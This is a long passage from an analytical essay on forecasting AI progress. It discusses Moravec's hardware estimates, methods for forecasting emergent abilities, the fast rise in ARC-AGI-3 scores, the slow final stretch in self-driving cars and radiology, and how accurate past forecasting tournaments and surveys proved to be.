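He got the 1974 figure by comparing switching operations in the brain with those in computer circuits. In the 1980s he began with the retina instead, because its function was better understood. A computer would need about a billion operations a second to detect edges and motion as the retina does. He scaled this up to the whole brain by neuron count, and later by volume, because neurons in the brain are much larger than those in the retina.

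Moravec was right that hardware was holding AI back, though his adviser John McCarthy thought that existing computers were fast enough and only theoretical breakthroughs were missing. Until about 1990, the computers available to AI researchers ran at about a million operations a second, a millionth of even Moravec's lowest estimate. Once computers became 100 times faster, robots began to do things that had been impossible, such as driving long distances at speed. Moravec was also right that computing would keep getting cheaper. In 2004 Virginia Tech spent about six million dollars to build a machine that exceeded 10^13 operations a second.

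Moravec's early dates were wrong partly because he assumed spending that never came, the same mistake Herbert Simon made about chess. He also assumed that machines would reach human intelligence as soon as the hardware was powerful enough. By 2004 several supercomputers had passed his estimate from the 1980s, but none came close to human intelligence. Moravec counted only the computing power needed to run a mind. A machine as fast as the brain would take 30 years to process what a person has processed by the age of 30, so training it in a few months requires about a hundred times more computing power.

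Large errors in estimates of the brain's computing power change hardware forecasts relatively little. Moravec found that the cost of transistors had been falling a hundredfold every decade, so raising his estimate from 10^12 to 10^14 operations per second delays the hardware by ten years. The inventor Ray Kurzweil used 10^16 in 1999 and predicted human-level AI in 2029. The full range from 10^12 to 10^16 shifts the hardware date by 20 years.

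In *ROBOT*, Moravec (1998) used chess to check his scale. He wrote that programs reached the world champion's level when their specialised hardware had about 3% of the brain's power. He thought Garry Kasparov could plausibly apply his brain to chess with 3% efficiency, and took this as support for the estimate.

That is a weak test, because 1% or 30% would have seemed just as plausible, but it does count against very low estimates of the brain's computing power. Three per cent of 10^14 is 3 × 10^12, so if the brain had only the 10^12 estimated in 1974, the machine would have needed three times the computing power of Kasparov's whole brain to play as well as he did. This argument assumes that the program used its hardware about as efficiently as a brain would. Nine years later, programs on ordinary PCs were stronger than any human, so the 1997 machine probably used far more computing power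 than the task required.

### Signals too faint for an ordinary test

A forecaster can also try to measure progress before it shows up in the score. Suppose one model solves a typical problem once in 10,000 attempts and its successor once in 1,000. The success rate has risen tenfold, but both models would probably score zero on a test with 200 problems and one attempt at each (the chances are 98% for the first and 82% for the second). More attempts at each problem would reveal the difference.

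Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, let a model keep trying each problem until it succeeded once or twice, up to 100,000 times. The score is the number of successes divided by the number of attempts. They trained models of different sizes, starting at 30 million parameters, and fitted the formula

success rate = exp(−c × size^(−a))

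where c and a are constants for the task. They then used the models with up to 1.5 billion parameters to predict the results of one with 2.4 billion.

They also tried a more detailed method that fits a separate curve to each problem. If a problem is too hard to give enough successes, the method gives the model partial credit based on the probability it assigns to the correct answer, even when it doesn't produce that answer. The table shows both methods' errors as a percentage of the actual success rate.

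| Task | Actual success rate | Error, one curve for the whole test | Error, separate curves and partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming, first set of models | 5.99% | 9% | 0.05% |
| Programming, second set | 4.28% | 21% | 3% |
| Working out dates | 0.35% | 9% | 2% |
| Naming films from emojis | 0.26% | 9% | 19% |

Hu and colleagues report only the 0.05% error in their abstract, which is the best of four results and probably partly luck. Errors of 2% to 20% are still impressive for success rates this low. But the forecasts did not reach far ahead. The largest model was 1.6 times the size of the next largest and, because training text grew with model size, took about 2.6 times the computing power to train.

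The formula also failed on five of eight further tests, which asked models to follow unusual patterns in a few examples. Success rose faster and faster relative to the formula, so a forecast from small models would have been too low. Hu and colleagues proved that requiring many correct steps cannot cause this, because the hardest step eventually limits progress. They suggest that larger models switch to a better internal way of solving the problem, but they showed only that this explanation fits the curves. The method is also unsuitable for multiple-choice tests, because lucky guesses hide a model's real ability.

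A few attempts per problem are not enough to predict how many problems a model will solve with more attempts. If a model solves 1% of problems when it tries each one once, it might have a 1% chance on every problem, or it might always solve one problem in a hundred and never the others. With 100 attempts at each problem, it would solve about 63% of them in the first case and still 1% in the second. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) proves more generally that results from a fixed number of attempts per problem only partly determine success with more attempts, however many problems the test contains.

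Forecasts based on partial credit work best when there are also some real successes to use. Hu and colleagues point out that the probability of the correct answer is not enough to work out the success rate, so they had to estimate the relationship between the two from easier problems. Berti and colleagues describe a variant by Zhang and colleagues (2024) that tracks simpler tasks whose scores are closely correlated with the later ability. This kind of forecast depends on the correlation still holding in larger models.

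Partial credit can also fail to show early progress. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) found that even the probability of the correct answer can stay flat until models reach a certain level, as Du and colleagues had found with MMLU. To get an earlier signal, Snell and colleagues fine-tuned models, training them a little further on examples of the task. Fine-tuned models begin to beat guessing at an earlier stage than ordinary ones, and the more examples they get, the earlier this happens. They fitted a curve to this shift, then extended it back to the handful of examples that an ordinary model sees in its instructions.

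They used versions of a 3-billion-parameter model saved at different points in its training, and checked the forecasts against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. On all four tasks, the predicted threshold, measured in training loss, was within 0.1 of the true one. They then left out the more advanced versions to see how early the method would have worked.

| Task | Furthest successful forecast, in training compute | Equivalent time at 4.9-fold growth a year |
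|---|---|---|
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 4.3 times | 11 months |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3.9 times | 10 months |
| CoLA (judging grammar) | 2.3 times | 6 months |
| CommonsenseQA (common sense) | 1.9 times | 5 months |

The warning would be shorter if training methods also improved, because later models would cross the threshold with less computing power. The method also predicts only when scores will start to rise, not how long they will then take to reach a professional's level.

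Snell and colleagues made one forecast for APPS, a harder test made up of programming problems. Meta's largest LLaMA 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved 0.16% of them. They estimated that a model of the same kind would begin to improve at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. They could not check this because no such model existed. They also doubt that fine-tuning would work as well for agents, which have to combine many skills.

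Forecasts reach much further once a model can do part of a task. Snell and colleagues note that OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's results from models trained with a thousandth of the computing power. That range is far longer than the fourfold range for tasks models can't yet do, which supports Erdil's view that extrapolation suits tasks on which AI has some competence. But the fourfold result also shows that data can support a short-range forecast for some pre-emergence tasks, without any estimate based on the brain.

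### ARC-AGI-3

In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation released a benchmark on which every leading model scored below 1%. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes 135 small, turn-based video games on a coloured grid. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept it only if at least two of the ten finished every level.

The score depends on how many moves the player needs:

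score for a level = (human's moves / AI's moves)²

The human number of moves comes from a slightly better than average player among those who finished the level. A system that takes twice as many moves scores 25%, and one that takes five times as many scores 4%. The test stops at five times the human number, and an unfinished level scores zero. A system that improved steadily from six times the human number to matching it would therefore go from 0% to 100%, with most of the gain at the end.

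The scores then rose very quickly. The right-hand column below gives results from set-ups that kept the model's reasoning between moves and summarised older material. In the standard set-up, a model carries forward only the notes it writes for itself.

| Model | Date in 2026 | Standard set-up | Reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | March | 0.26% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | April | 0.43% | – |
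| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The first score is from The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, and the September ones are from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI measured the 38.3% itself, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Faisal (2026) reports the final 100% in *ARC Prize 2026*, and Zvi quotes ARC Prize's standard score of 70.3%.

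A straight-line forecast from the spring scores was useless. GPT-5.5 came out about a month after the launch, and a line from GPT-5.4's score through GPT-5.5's reaches 100% after almost 50 years. If the odds instead kept growing at the same rate, the score would reach 50% in about March 2027. That forecast is far better, but the data did not justify it. Claude Opus 4.6's reported score went from 0.25% on launch day to 0.50% in the benchmark's paper, and its successor, Opus 4.7, got 0.18%, according to ddxgz in *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*. A forecaster comparing the two Opus models would have found a decline.

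Results from the two earlier benchmarks in the series, also available in March, were more useful. The previous one, a set of static puzzles, had started similarly. In May 2025 the best models scored 3% on it, and *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) treated anything below 5% as noise, but less than a year later models had nearly saturated the benchmark. Progress on the original version was much slower, with the best competition entry solving about 20% in 2020 and 53.5% in 2024. From these two cases alone, a forecaster could have expected success on the new benchmark to take anywhere from one year to more than five.

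Some results suggested that models could already do more than their scores showed. Researchers at Duke University let Claude Opus 4.6 write small programs to search the record of its own moves. Its score rose from 0% to 97.1% on one game but stayed at zero on another. The ARC Prize Foundation concluded that hand-built aids do not carry over to unfamiliar games. But the experiment also suggested that poor memory for earlier moves was part of the problem, and developers could fix that without a new kind of model. The foundation expected companies to build the best such ideas into their products. Four months later, preserving GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning raised its score nearly fivefold.

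The foundation argued in its paper that developers can automate a task when their models know enough about the field and success can be checked exactly. This was another reason to expect fast progress, because a player either finishes a level of the games or doesn't, and the format was now public. Developers could generate similar games and train on them, as the foundation believed they had done with the earlier puzzles. This evidence would have supported roughly an even chance of a 50% score within a year, but it could not have shown that the score would reach 50% in less than six months.

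By July there was a usable trend. After GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, Alberto said that extending the line would put saturation at the end of the year. Extrapolating the growth in the odds from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol gives a similar date, with scores reaching 50% in late September and 90% around the start of December. Astra passed 50% three weeks earlier than that projection, but by November the best standard score was only 70.3%. With reasoning preserved, the benchmark was saturated by early September. The accuracy of the forecast therefore depends on which set-up it was about, which few people would have thought to specify in March.

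It is less clear what we can infer from the rise about other tasks. François Chollet, who created the series, had said in the spring that any rapid improvement would be real progress towards general intelligence, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. Some of the improvement looks general. ARC Prize found that Astra needed fewer moves than the median human on 96% of levels, and that it worked out the rules of unfamiliar games and wrote them down in its own shorthand.

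Some of Claude Opus 5's gain on ARC-AGI-3 may be specific to the format. On a private set of puzzle games called Witness, the model improved on its predecessor far less than it had on ARC-AGI-3, and it did worse than its predecessor on a game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Guanghan Ning, who built Witness, sees this as consistent with training on games similar to those in ARC-AGI-3, though his test can't show how Anthropic trained the model. Forecasters interested in how well AI handles new situations should therefore expect slower progress than the ARC-AGI-3 scores imply, and should check it on games that developers have not seen.

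## Where AI has stayed between competent and expert for years

In September 2012, Google's self-driving cars had covered more than 300,000 miles without an accident, according to Google, and its co-founder Sergey Brin expected the public to ride in such cars within five years. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that neural networks would obviously be better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten. Both men had seen systems do part of the task well, and both predictions were much too early. Progress was slow because the remaining failures were rare and the experts' jobs included more than the task developers had measured.

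### Removing the last failures

Suppose a system completes 99% of its trips without a failure and an expert completes 99.99%. They differ by less than one percentage point, but the system fails once in 100 trips and the expert once in 10,000. Developers have to remove 99 of every 100 failures to match the expert. That takes about 6.6 halvings of the failure rate, or 6.6 years if each halving takes a year. Getting from 50% to 99% takes 5.6 halvings, so a system at 99% is less than halfway from 50% to the expert's level, measured in halvings.

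A fixed time per halving may be too optimistic, because systems learn from failures and these become scarcer. If developers need to see 100 failures to halve the failure rate, a system that succeeds on 99% of trips needs about 10,000 trips for the first halving, 20,000 for the next, and so on. Reaching 99.99% then takes roughly 100 times as many trips as the first halving. To keep a steady pace, developers would have to double the number of trips with each halving or create the rare situations artificially. Checking the result also takes more trips as the failure rate falls. About 300 trips without a failure show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in 100, but it takes 30,000 to show that it fails less than once in 10,000.

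Liu and Feng (2024) explain in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* why rare failures are hard to learn from. A neural network learns by averaging small adjustments computed from many examples. Nearly all driving is uneventful and teaches a network little about avoiding crashes, but still adds noise to the average. Their longer version, *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022), proves that if one example in a million is informative, including the uneventful examples makes the variance of the average at least a million times larger. The proof assumes that uneventful examples are as noisy as informative ones, which is most plausible early in training. Leaving out the uneventful examples is hard in practice because developers first have to find the informative moments, which include near misses as well as crashes.

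Liu and Feng put the number of states in Go at 10^360, and programs still mastered it, so a huge number of possible situations is not enough to cause this problem. Liu and Feng also point out that people learn to drive in less than 100 hours, so a system that could reason about unfamiliar situations might not need many examples of each. If general-purpose models bring that ability to driving, past progress will be a poor guide to how long each halving takes.

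### The rest of the job

Suppose the measured task takes 60% of a professional's time. An AI system that did this task instantly and perfectly would let one person do 2.5 times as much work (1/0.4), but someone would still have to do the other 40%. We also can't use the trend on the measured task to forecast when AI will be able to do the rest, which may not have a score.

Taxi driving includes a lot of this unmeasured work. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) describes how Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, pays gig workers around $20 for tasks like closing a door that a passenger left open. Its cars also request advice from remote staff when they get stuck. Brooks, a roboticist, once had to stand in front of an empty Waymo three times to stop it squeezing past a delivery truck outside his house. He thinks any human driver would have understood the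 situation and turned round.

### Forecasts of self-driving cars

By 2015 several companies had announced that they would mass-produce self-driving cars before 2020. The table gives some of the best-known dated forecasts. Brin's comes from the Mountain View Voice (2012), Ford's from a press release reprinted by Electrek (2016), and the others from a timeline by Quartz.

| Who | Made in | Forecast | What happened |
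|---|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin, Google | 2012 | the public can ride in self-driving cars within five years | first public driverless service in 2020 |
| Elon Musk, Tesla | 2016 | a Tesla drives itself from New York to Los Angeles by the end of 2017 | still not done in 2019 |
| Carlos Ghosn, Renault-Nissan | 2016 | autonomous cars in cities by 2020, driverless cars probably in 2025 | nearly all systems on sale in 2026 still needed an attentive driver |
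| Ford | 2016 | a high-volume car in 2021 that needs no driver under certain conditions | no such car on the market by late 2022 |
| John Zimmer, Lyft | 2016 | most Lyft rides in self-driving cars by 2021 | Lyft later moved the date to 2029 |

In 2017, Brooks collected 20 forecasts by executives of when driverless cars would arrive. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and he finds that none of those had come true. His standard is strict, since he doesn't count a car as driverless if remote staff help it. When Tesla promised a million robotaxis for 2020, both Brooks and the investor Kai-Fu Lee doubted it.

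The sceptics made mistakes too. In 2018 Brooks predicted that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. He concedes that Waymo's San Francisco service looked and felt like one in 2024, although he objects to its remote staff and the limits on where it stops.

The early driving records contained much less information than they seemed to. MPR News' *Calif. governor signs driverless cars bill* (2012) reported that Google's cars had driven 300,000 miles without an accident. In 2022, US police recorded about 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles driven. At that rate, an ordinary driver would have a 37% chance of covering 300,000 miles without a recorded crash. Google's cars also had people on board who could take over.

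Later data were also hard to interpret. *Examining accident reports involving autonomous vehicles in California* found one crash per 42,017 miles of testing between September 2014 and March 2017, compared with about one per 500,000 miles for conventional cars. The autonomous vehicles' crash rate was thus 12 times as high, a gap of 3.6 halvings. But the companies had to report even trivial contact. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from a safety institute funded by US insurers, estimates that people would have reported only 22% of such crashes to the police. The 500,000-mile figure also appears to count crashes, but a fair comparison would count crashed vehicles, and many crashes involve two. Both corrections together shrink the gap to a factor of about 1.6, although they rely on numbers from later years.

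Even the corrected figure doesn't measure how far the software was from human driving ability, because test drivers prevented an unknown number of crashes. In 2021 companies in California reported about one disengagement per 50,000 miles, meaning that the automation stopped driving and a person took over. American drivers have about one fatal crash per 100 million miles. The ratio of these rates doesn't show how far the software had left to go, since most disengagements would not have ended in a crash, let alone a death.

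### Which thresholds driving has passed

Some of the forecasts in the table look less wrong now than they did in 2020. Whether self-driving cars have passed a given threshold depends heavily on how that threshold is defined.

| Threshold | When cars reached it |
|---|---|
| Long distances with a person ready to take over | by 2012 |
| Public rides with nobody at the wheel | 2020, in Phoenix |
| Fewer injury crashes than the average driver on city streets | between 2021 and 2024 |
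| Fewer injury crashes than a sober, attentive driver | unknown |
| Reliable freeway driving | not yet |
| The whole job of a taxi driver, without human help | not yet |
| Any road in any weather | not yet |

Waymo reports that its cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles over 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026. The rate for people driving in the same areas was 3.77, so Waymo's was 82% lower. Its rate of crashes with serious injuries or deaths was 95% lower. The company did this analysis itself, but IIHS found a similar reduction in injury crashes, 81%, over about 50 million of those miles, driven from 2021 to 2024. When IIHS counted every crash serious enough to report to the police, the reduction was smaller, at 68% overall and 35% in San Francisco.

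This is good evidence that Waymo's cars are safer than the average driver on the streets where they operate, though that average includes people who are drunk, tired or distracted. Waymo would like to compare its crash rate with that of alert, sober drivers, but nobody knows how many miles such people drive. To match Waymo, those drivers would need an injury crash rate less than a fifth of the average driver's. Waymo has also driven too few miles to settle whether its cars have fewer fatal crashes. At one fatal crash per 100 million miles, human drivers would have about 2.7 in the distance Waymo has covered. Even a record of no fatal crashes would not quite meet the usual standard of evidence, because drivers at the human rate would have a 7% chance of the same record.

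Waymo's comparison with human drivers also leaves out freeways, where the company has had the most trouble. It had been aiming for freeway driving since the project began in 2009 but didn't offer it to the public until November 2025. Its co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, called freeway driving "very easy to learn but very hard to master" (Baron, *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*).

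Unusual events turned out to be the difficulty. In May 2026 Waymo paused freeway rides because its cars had been entering construction zones. Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles in June (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*) and resumed the rides in July (Engadget, *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*). On 5 November three cars drove into another closed construction zone, and the next day one tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. California barred Waymo from its freeways on 11 November, and the company stopped freeway rides in all its markets the same day (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*).

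Waymo says that the construction-zone incidents caused no injuries or collisions, so a forecaster who followed only the crash rate would have missed them. Developers had also worked on the problem for months without fixing it. Over the same year or so, Waymo's cars drove past stopped school buses and into flooded streets. When CNN investigated hundreds of incidents, Waymo replied that they were largely isolated, according to Scripps News' *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. That may be true of each kind of incident, but new kinds keep appearing.

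Averages also hide failures that happen to many cars at once. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars got through more than 7,000 dark traffic lights. But many cars sent requests to remote staff to confirm what to do, the staff could not keep up, and waiting cars blocked junctions. Human drivers get confused too, but they don't all depend on the same remote staff.

Self-driving cars passed the average driver on city streets, by one important measure, 12 to 15 years after Google's project began, though Scott Alexander thought they had stalled in 2017. This was slower than the industry had promised but not slow compared with chess, where programs took about 15 years to go from master level to the level of the best human.

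### Radiology

The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the room when Hinton spoke about radiology in 2016, separates Hinton's prediction from his advice to stop training radiologists. The prediction, as quoted by The New Republic, was that deep learning would "do better than radiologists" within five years, though it might take ten. The advice depended on both this forecast of skill and an unstated forecast about jobs.

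The forecast of skill was partly right. Image-reading systems are now common tools, and Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner's prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete* reports that by 2025 one US health system was using more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology and cardiology. On some kinds of image, AI may already be more accurate on average than a skilled radiologist. But the radiologist Curtis Langlotz points out in Knowable Magazine that such a system would still make some mistakes that people would not. Someone then has to find the few wrong answers. If the system can't flag its doubtful answers, that person has to check every scan, and AI saves much less time than one would expect from its accuracy.

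Hinton's implied forecast about jobs was wrong. Eight years after his remarks, a young doctor wrote in The New Republic that the United States had its largest shortage of radiologists ever, with some centres months behind on scans. The doctor also knew a few people who had chosen other careers because of predictions like Hinton's, so the forecast may have made the shortage slightly worse. *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that radiologists earned an average of $571,000 in 2025 and that demand for them is growing fast.

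Hinton explained his mistake in an interview published on 8 June 2026, Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026). He gave two main reasons:

- When AI makes reading scans faster and cheaper, hospitals do more scans. He had not expected demand to grow in this way.
- His idea of a radiologist came from one former student, who didn't particularly like people and had taken a job where he only read scans. Most radiologists do other things too, such as discussing treatment with people.

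If AI let each radiologist handle 2.5 times as many scans, hospitals would need fewer radiologists only if the number of scans grew by less than a factor of 2.5. Forecasting jobs therefore requires estimating demand, which benchmarks don't measure.

Both reasons explain why radiologists kept their jobs, but not why AI still doesn't read nearly all scans by itself. Hinton accepts that he was "way early" about that too, but he still expects it to happen, with radiologists consulted on a few tricky cases. His remark that he didn't understand the work well enough explains only part of the delay. Rare mistakes and the harm from missing a disease probably explain much of the rest, though the interview doesn't test this. According to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*, he had said in 2025 that he meant only image analysis in 2016 and was wrong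 about the timing but not the direction. That claim is hard to prove wrong because he gave no new date.

### Which cases people remember

People remember chess, Go and the famous language-model tests largely because AI won. AI Impacts could measure how long programs took to cross the human range only on tasks where they had reached a high human level, because the total time is unknown until then.

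Leaving out unfinished cases makes progress look faster than it is. Suppose AI reaches intermediate skill on ten tasks in the same year, then reaches expert level on five of them after five years and on the other five after 30 years. Someone who averages only the finished cases after ten years will get five years, but the average for all ten tasks is 17.5 years. A better record would include the five unfinished tasks as "at least ten years".

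Driving and radiology are selected cases too, because people remember them for their failed forecasts. They show that slow progress near expert level is possible, but not how common it is. Estimating that would require a list of tasks drawn up before anyone knew the results. Brooks's 20 forecasts are closer to such a list, since he collected them in 2017, but they all concern one technology and come from executives with reasons to sound confident.

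### What the slow cases have in common

Errors in driving and radiology can kill people, and neither field has a complete list of the situations that may come up. It can also take a long time to find out whether a decision was right. A missed tumour may not show for years, and a driving system can cover many thousands of miles before its next serious mistake.

AI improved quickly at forecasting world events, even though the task has two of the three features on this list. Questions often take months to resolve, and they can be about almost anything. On ForecastBench, AI systems went from forecasting worse than the general public to probably matching superforecasters in about two years. So slow feedback and an open-ended range of situations are not enough to make progress slow.

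The missing feature is harmful errors. A bad forecast on a test hurts nobody, so developers can keep entering new systems to see how they do. Harmful errors can also delay a system's use after it has the skill, because regulators and hospitals want proof. The reliability of the humans it has to match may matter more. Superforecasters are often wrong, so a system can match them while making many mistakes, but human drivers are so reliable that a system has to remove nearly all of its serious failures to equal them.

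For tasks like driving, a forecaster should therefore track the failure rate instead of the success rate, and estimate how many more times it must halve to match an expert's. The failure rate has to include failures that do no damage. For freeway driving, that means recording how many times cars enter closed roads per million miles, as well as how many times they crash.

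## How accurate people's forecasts have been, and what misled them

Executives who promised driverless cars by 2020 were too optimistic, but since 2021 people forecasting language models have more often underestimated progress. Several organisations have collected such forecasts as numbers with deadlines, often with written reasons, so we can measure the errors and identify some of their causes.

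### The MATH contest

MATH is a set of problems from competitions for the best US high-school mathematicians. When it came out in January 2021, the best model solved about 7% of them. Planned Obsolescence's *Language models surprised us* reports that computer science students solved between 40% and 90%, so a model scoring 50% would be near the bottom of the students' range.

In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, ran a contest in which Hypermind's paid forecasters predicted future scores. They expected about 13% by June 2022 and 52% by 2025. The second figure astonished Steinhardt, who was not sure his own range would have reached 50%. On 29 June 2022, a day before the first deadline, Google published Minerva, a model that scored 50.3%.

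The forecasters expected the score to rise from 7% to 52% in four years, which means the odds of solving a problem would roughly double every year. Scores follow this kind of curve, rather than a straight line, when underlying ability improves steadily, so the shape of the forecast was sensible. But the forecast was far too slow, because the odds actually rose about 13-fold in one year.

The size of this error depends on a single paper. Two days before the deadline, the best published score was still about 7%, so a forecast of 13% would have seemed slightly high. But the same forecasters also underestimated progress on MMLU, predicting a rise from 44% to 57% when the best model reached 68%. In a second contest, for 2023, forecasters again underestimated progress and AI experts predicted even less of it, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025).

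### The persuasion tournament

From June to October 2022, 169 people took part in the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. According to Williams, who wrote about the tournament with the institute, 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts. Participants made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams and wrote down the best arguments for higher and lower forecasts.

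By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened on four measures of AI progress:

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
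| Best score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

On the Olympiad question, the Brier scores work out to 0.95 for the superforecasters and 0.84 for the experts, both much worse than the 0.25 that a forecast of 50% would have scored. The AI systems that won gold were still below the best human contestants, because every system failed the sixth problem, which is usually the hardest. A year later, several systems got full marks, according to *Hurtling through 2026*.

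Anyone who expected language models to improve slowly was likely to miss all four results, so the table is closer to evidence of one big mistake than of four separate ones. If the results had been independent, the chance of all four happening would have been 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' probabilities and 1 in 500 by the experts', but judging the forecasters by those figures is too harsh.

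Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the experts. The experts were more optimistic than the superforecasters about both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Their better AI forecasts therefore don't necessarily show that they understood AI better.

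Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual participants did not beat the simple rules of assuming no change or extending the current trend. Many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and the rules do well on both. On the AI tests, a forecast of "no change" would have been very inaccurate. The overall result is therefore a good reason to check forecasts against simple rules, but it is weak evidence about which rule suits AI.

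The median of all participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. There was weak evidence that it beat a forecast of no change, but none that it beat extrapolating the trend.

### The AI Digest survey for 2025

The website AI Digest asked people to predict where several AI measures would stand at the end of 2025. Epoch AI analysed the answers of 421 forecasters, most of whom had found the survey through AI Digest's newsletter or posts on X. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* notes that OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, so some forecasters knew of much higher scores than others did.

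| Benchmark | Best score before o3 | With o3 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.60 | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 55% | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | – | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | – | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

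The typical (root-mean-square) error on the four percentage scores was about 12 points. Two-step forecasting from release dates had an error of 8 to 10 points, but it was sometimes used to forecast over a much shorter period.

The overall median forecast for FrontierMath was nearly exact, but this is less impressive than correctly predicting a jump from 2% to 40%. People who answered before o3 gave a median about 30% below the final result, while those who answered afterwards were about 10% too high, and these errors cancelled. OpenAI also measured o3's 24% itself, and Epoch AI's highest score for o3 was only 18.7%.

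The short horizon can't fully explain why this group did so much better than the MATH forecasters, because the first MATH deadline was also only about a year away. One difference is experience with AI. Nearly three quarters of the group said they had some professional or academic background in it, though mostly five years or less. By then people had also watched several benchmarks go from low scores to saturation, whereas in 2021 MATH had one low score and no visible trend. The later respondents had also already seen o3's results, which were a large part of the year's progress.

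Optimism about AI in general doesn't seem to have made forecasts more accurate. The half of the group who expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030 were slightly less accurate on the benchmarks than the others, although the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.39). It is hard to say how much each of the other explanations contributed, because no second group answered the same questions under different conditions.

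The same people did worse on questions that weren't about benchmarks. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025, but it was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's biggest problem, about three times the actual share.

### Todd's comparison and the expert panel

In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, made a broader comparison in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). He checked forecasts from the previous 18 months against results, measure by measure. He included his own forecasts from a March 2025 article and from a forecasting panel he joined that August.

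In his ranking, superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and he suggests reading their "six months" as six to 18 months.

| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
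| LiveCodeBench Pro (programming) | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Revenue of the largest AI company | $38 billion in September 2026 (*AI 2027*) | about $65 billion |

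Having more recent information did not guarantee a better forecast. Todd's forecast for FrontierMath was higher than most of the panel's. But AI Digest's respondents, who made their forecasts before he did, expected a score of 40% a full year before he expected 32%.

Todd checked end-of-December forecasts in October, which biases his results toward finding underestimates, though he doesn't discuss this. A best-ever score can rise but not fall, so by October a forecast could be shown to be too low but not too high. The only forecast he thought might prove too optimistic was his own median of $225 billion for leading companies' revenue at the end of 2026, which hasn't been settled yet. Even so, this bias can't explain a miss as large as 32% against 94%.

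Many individual forecasts for 2025 were too high. *2025 in AI predictions* lists a forecast of 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions, but found a best score of 37.2%. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found that OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the AI 2027 scenario, but its market value and the speed-up of AI research were several months behind.

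The Forecasting Research Institute runs the panel that Todd joined. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes its 339 experts, who make new forecasts every month. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. Most of the deadlines are years away, but there are a few early results.

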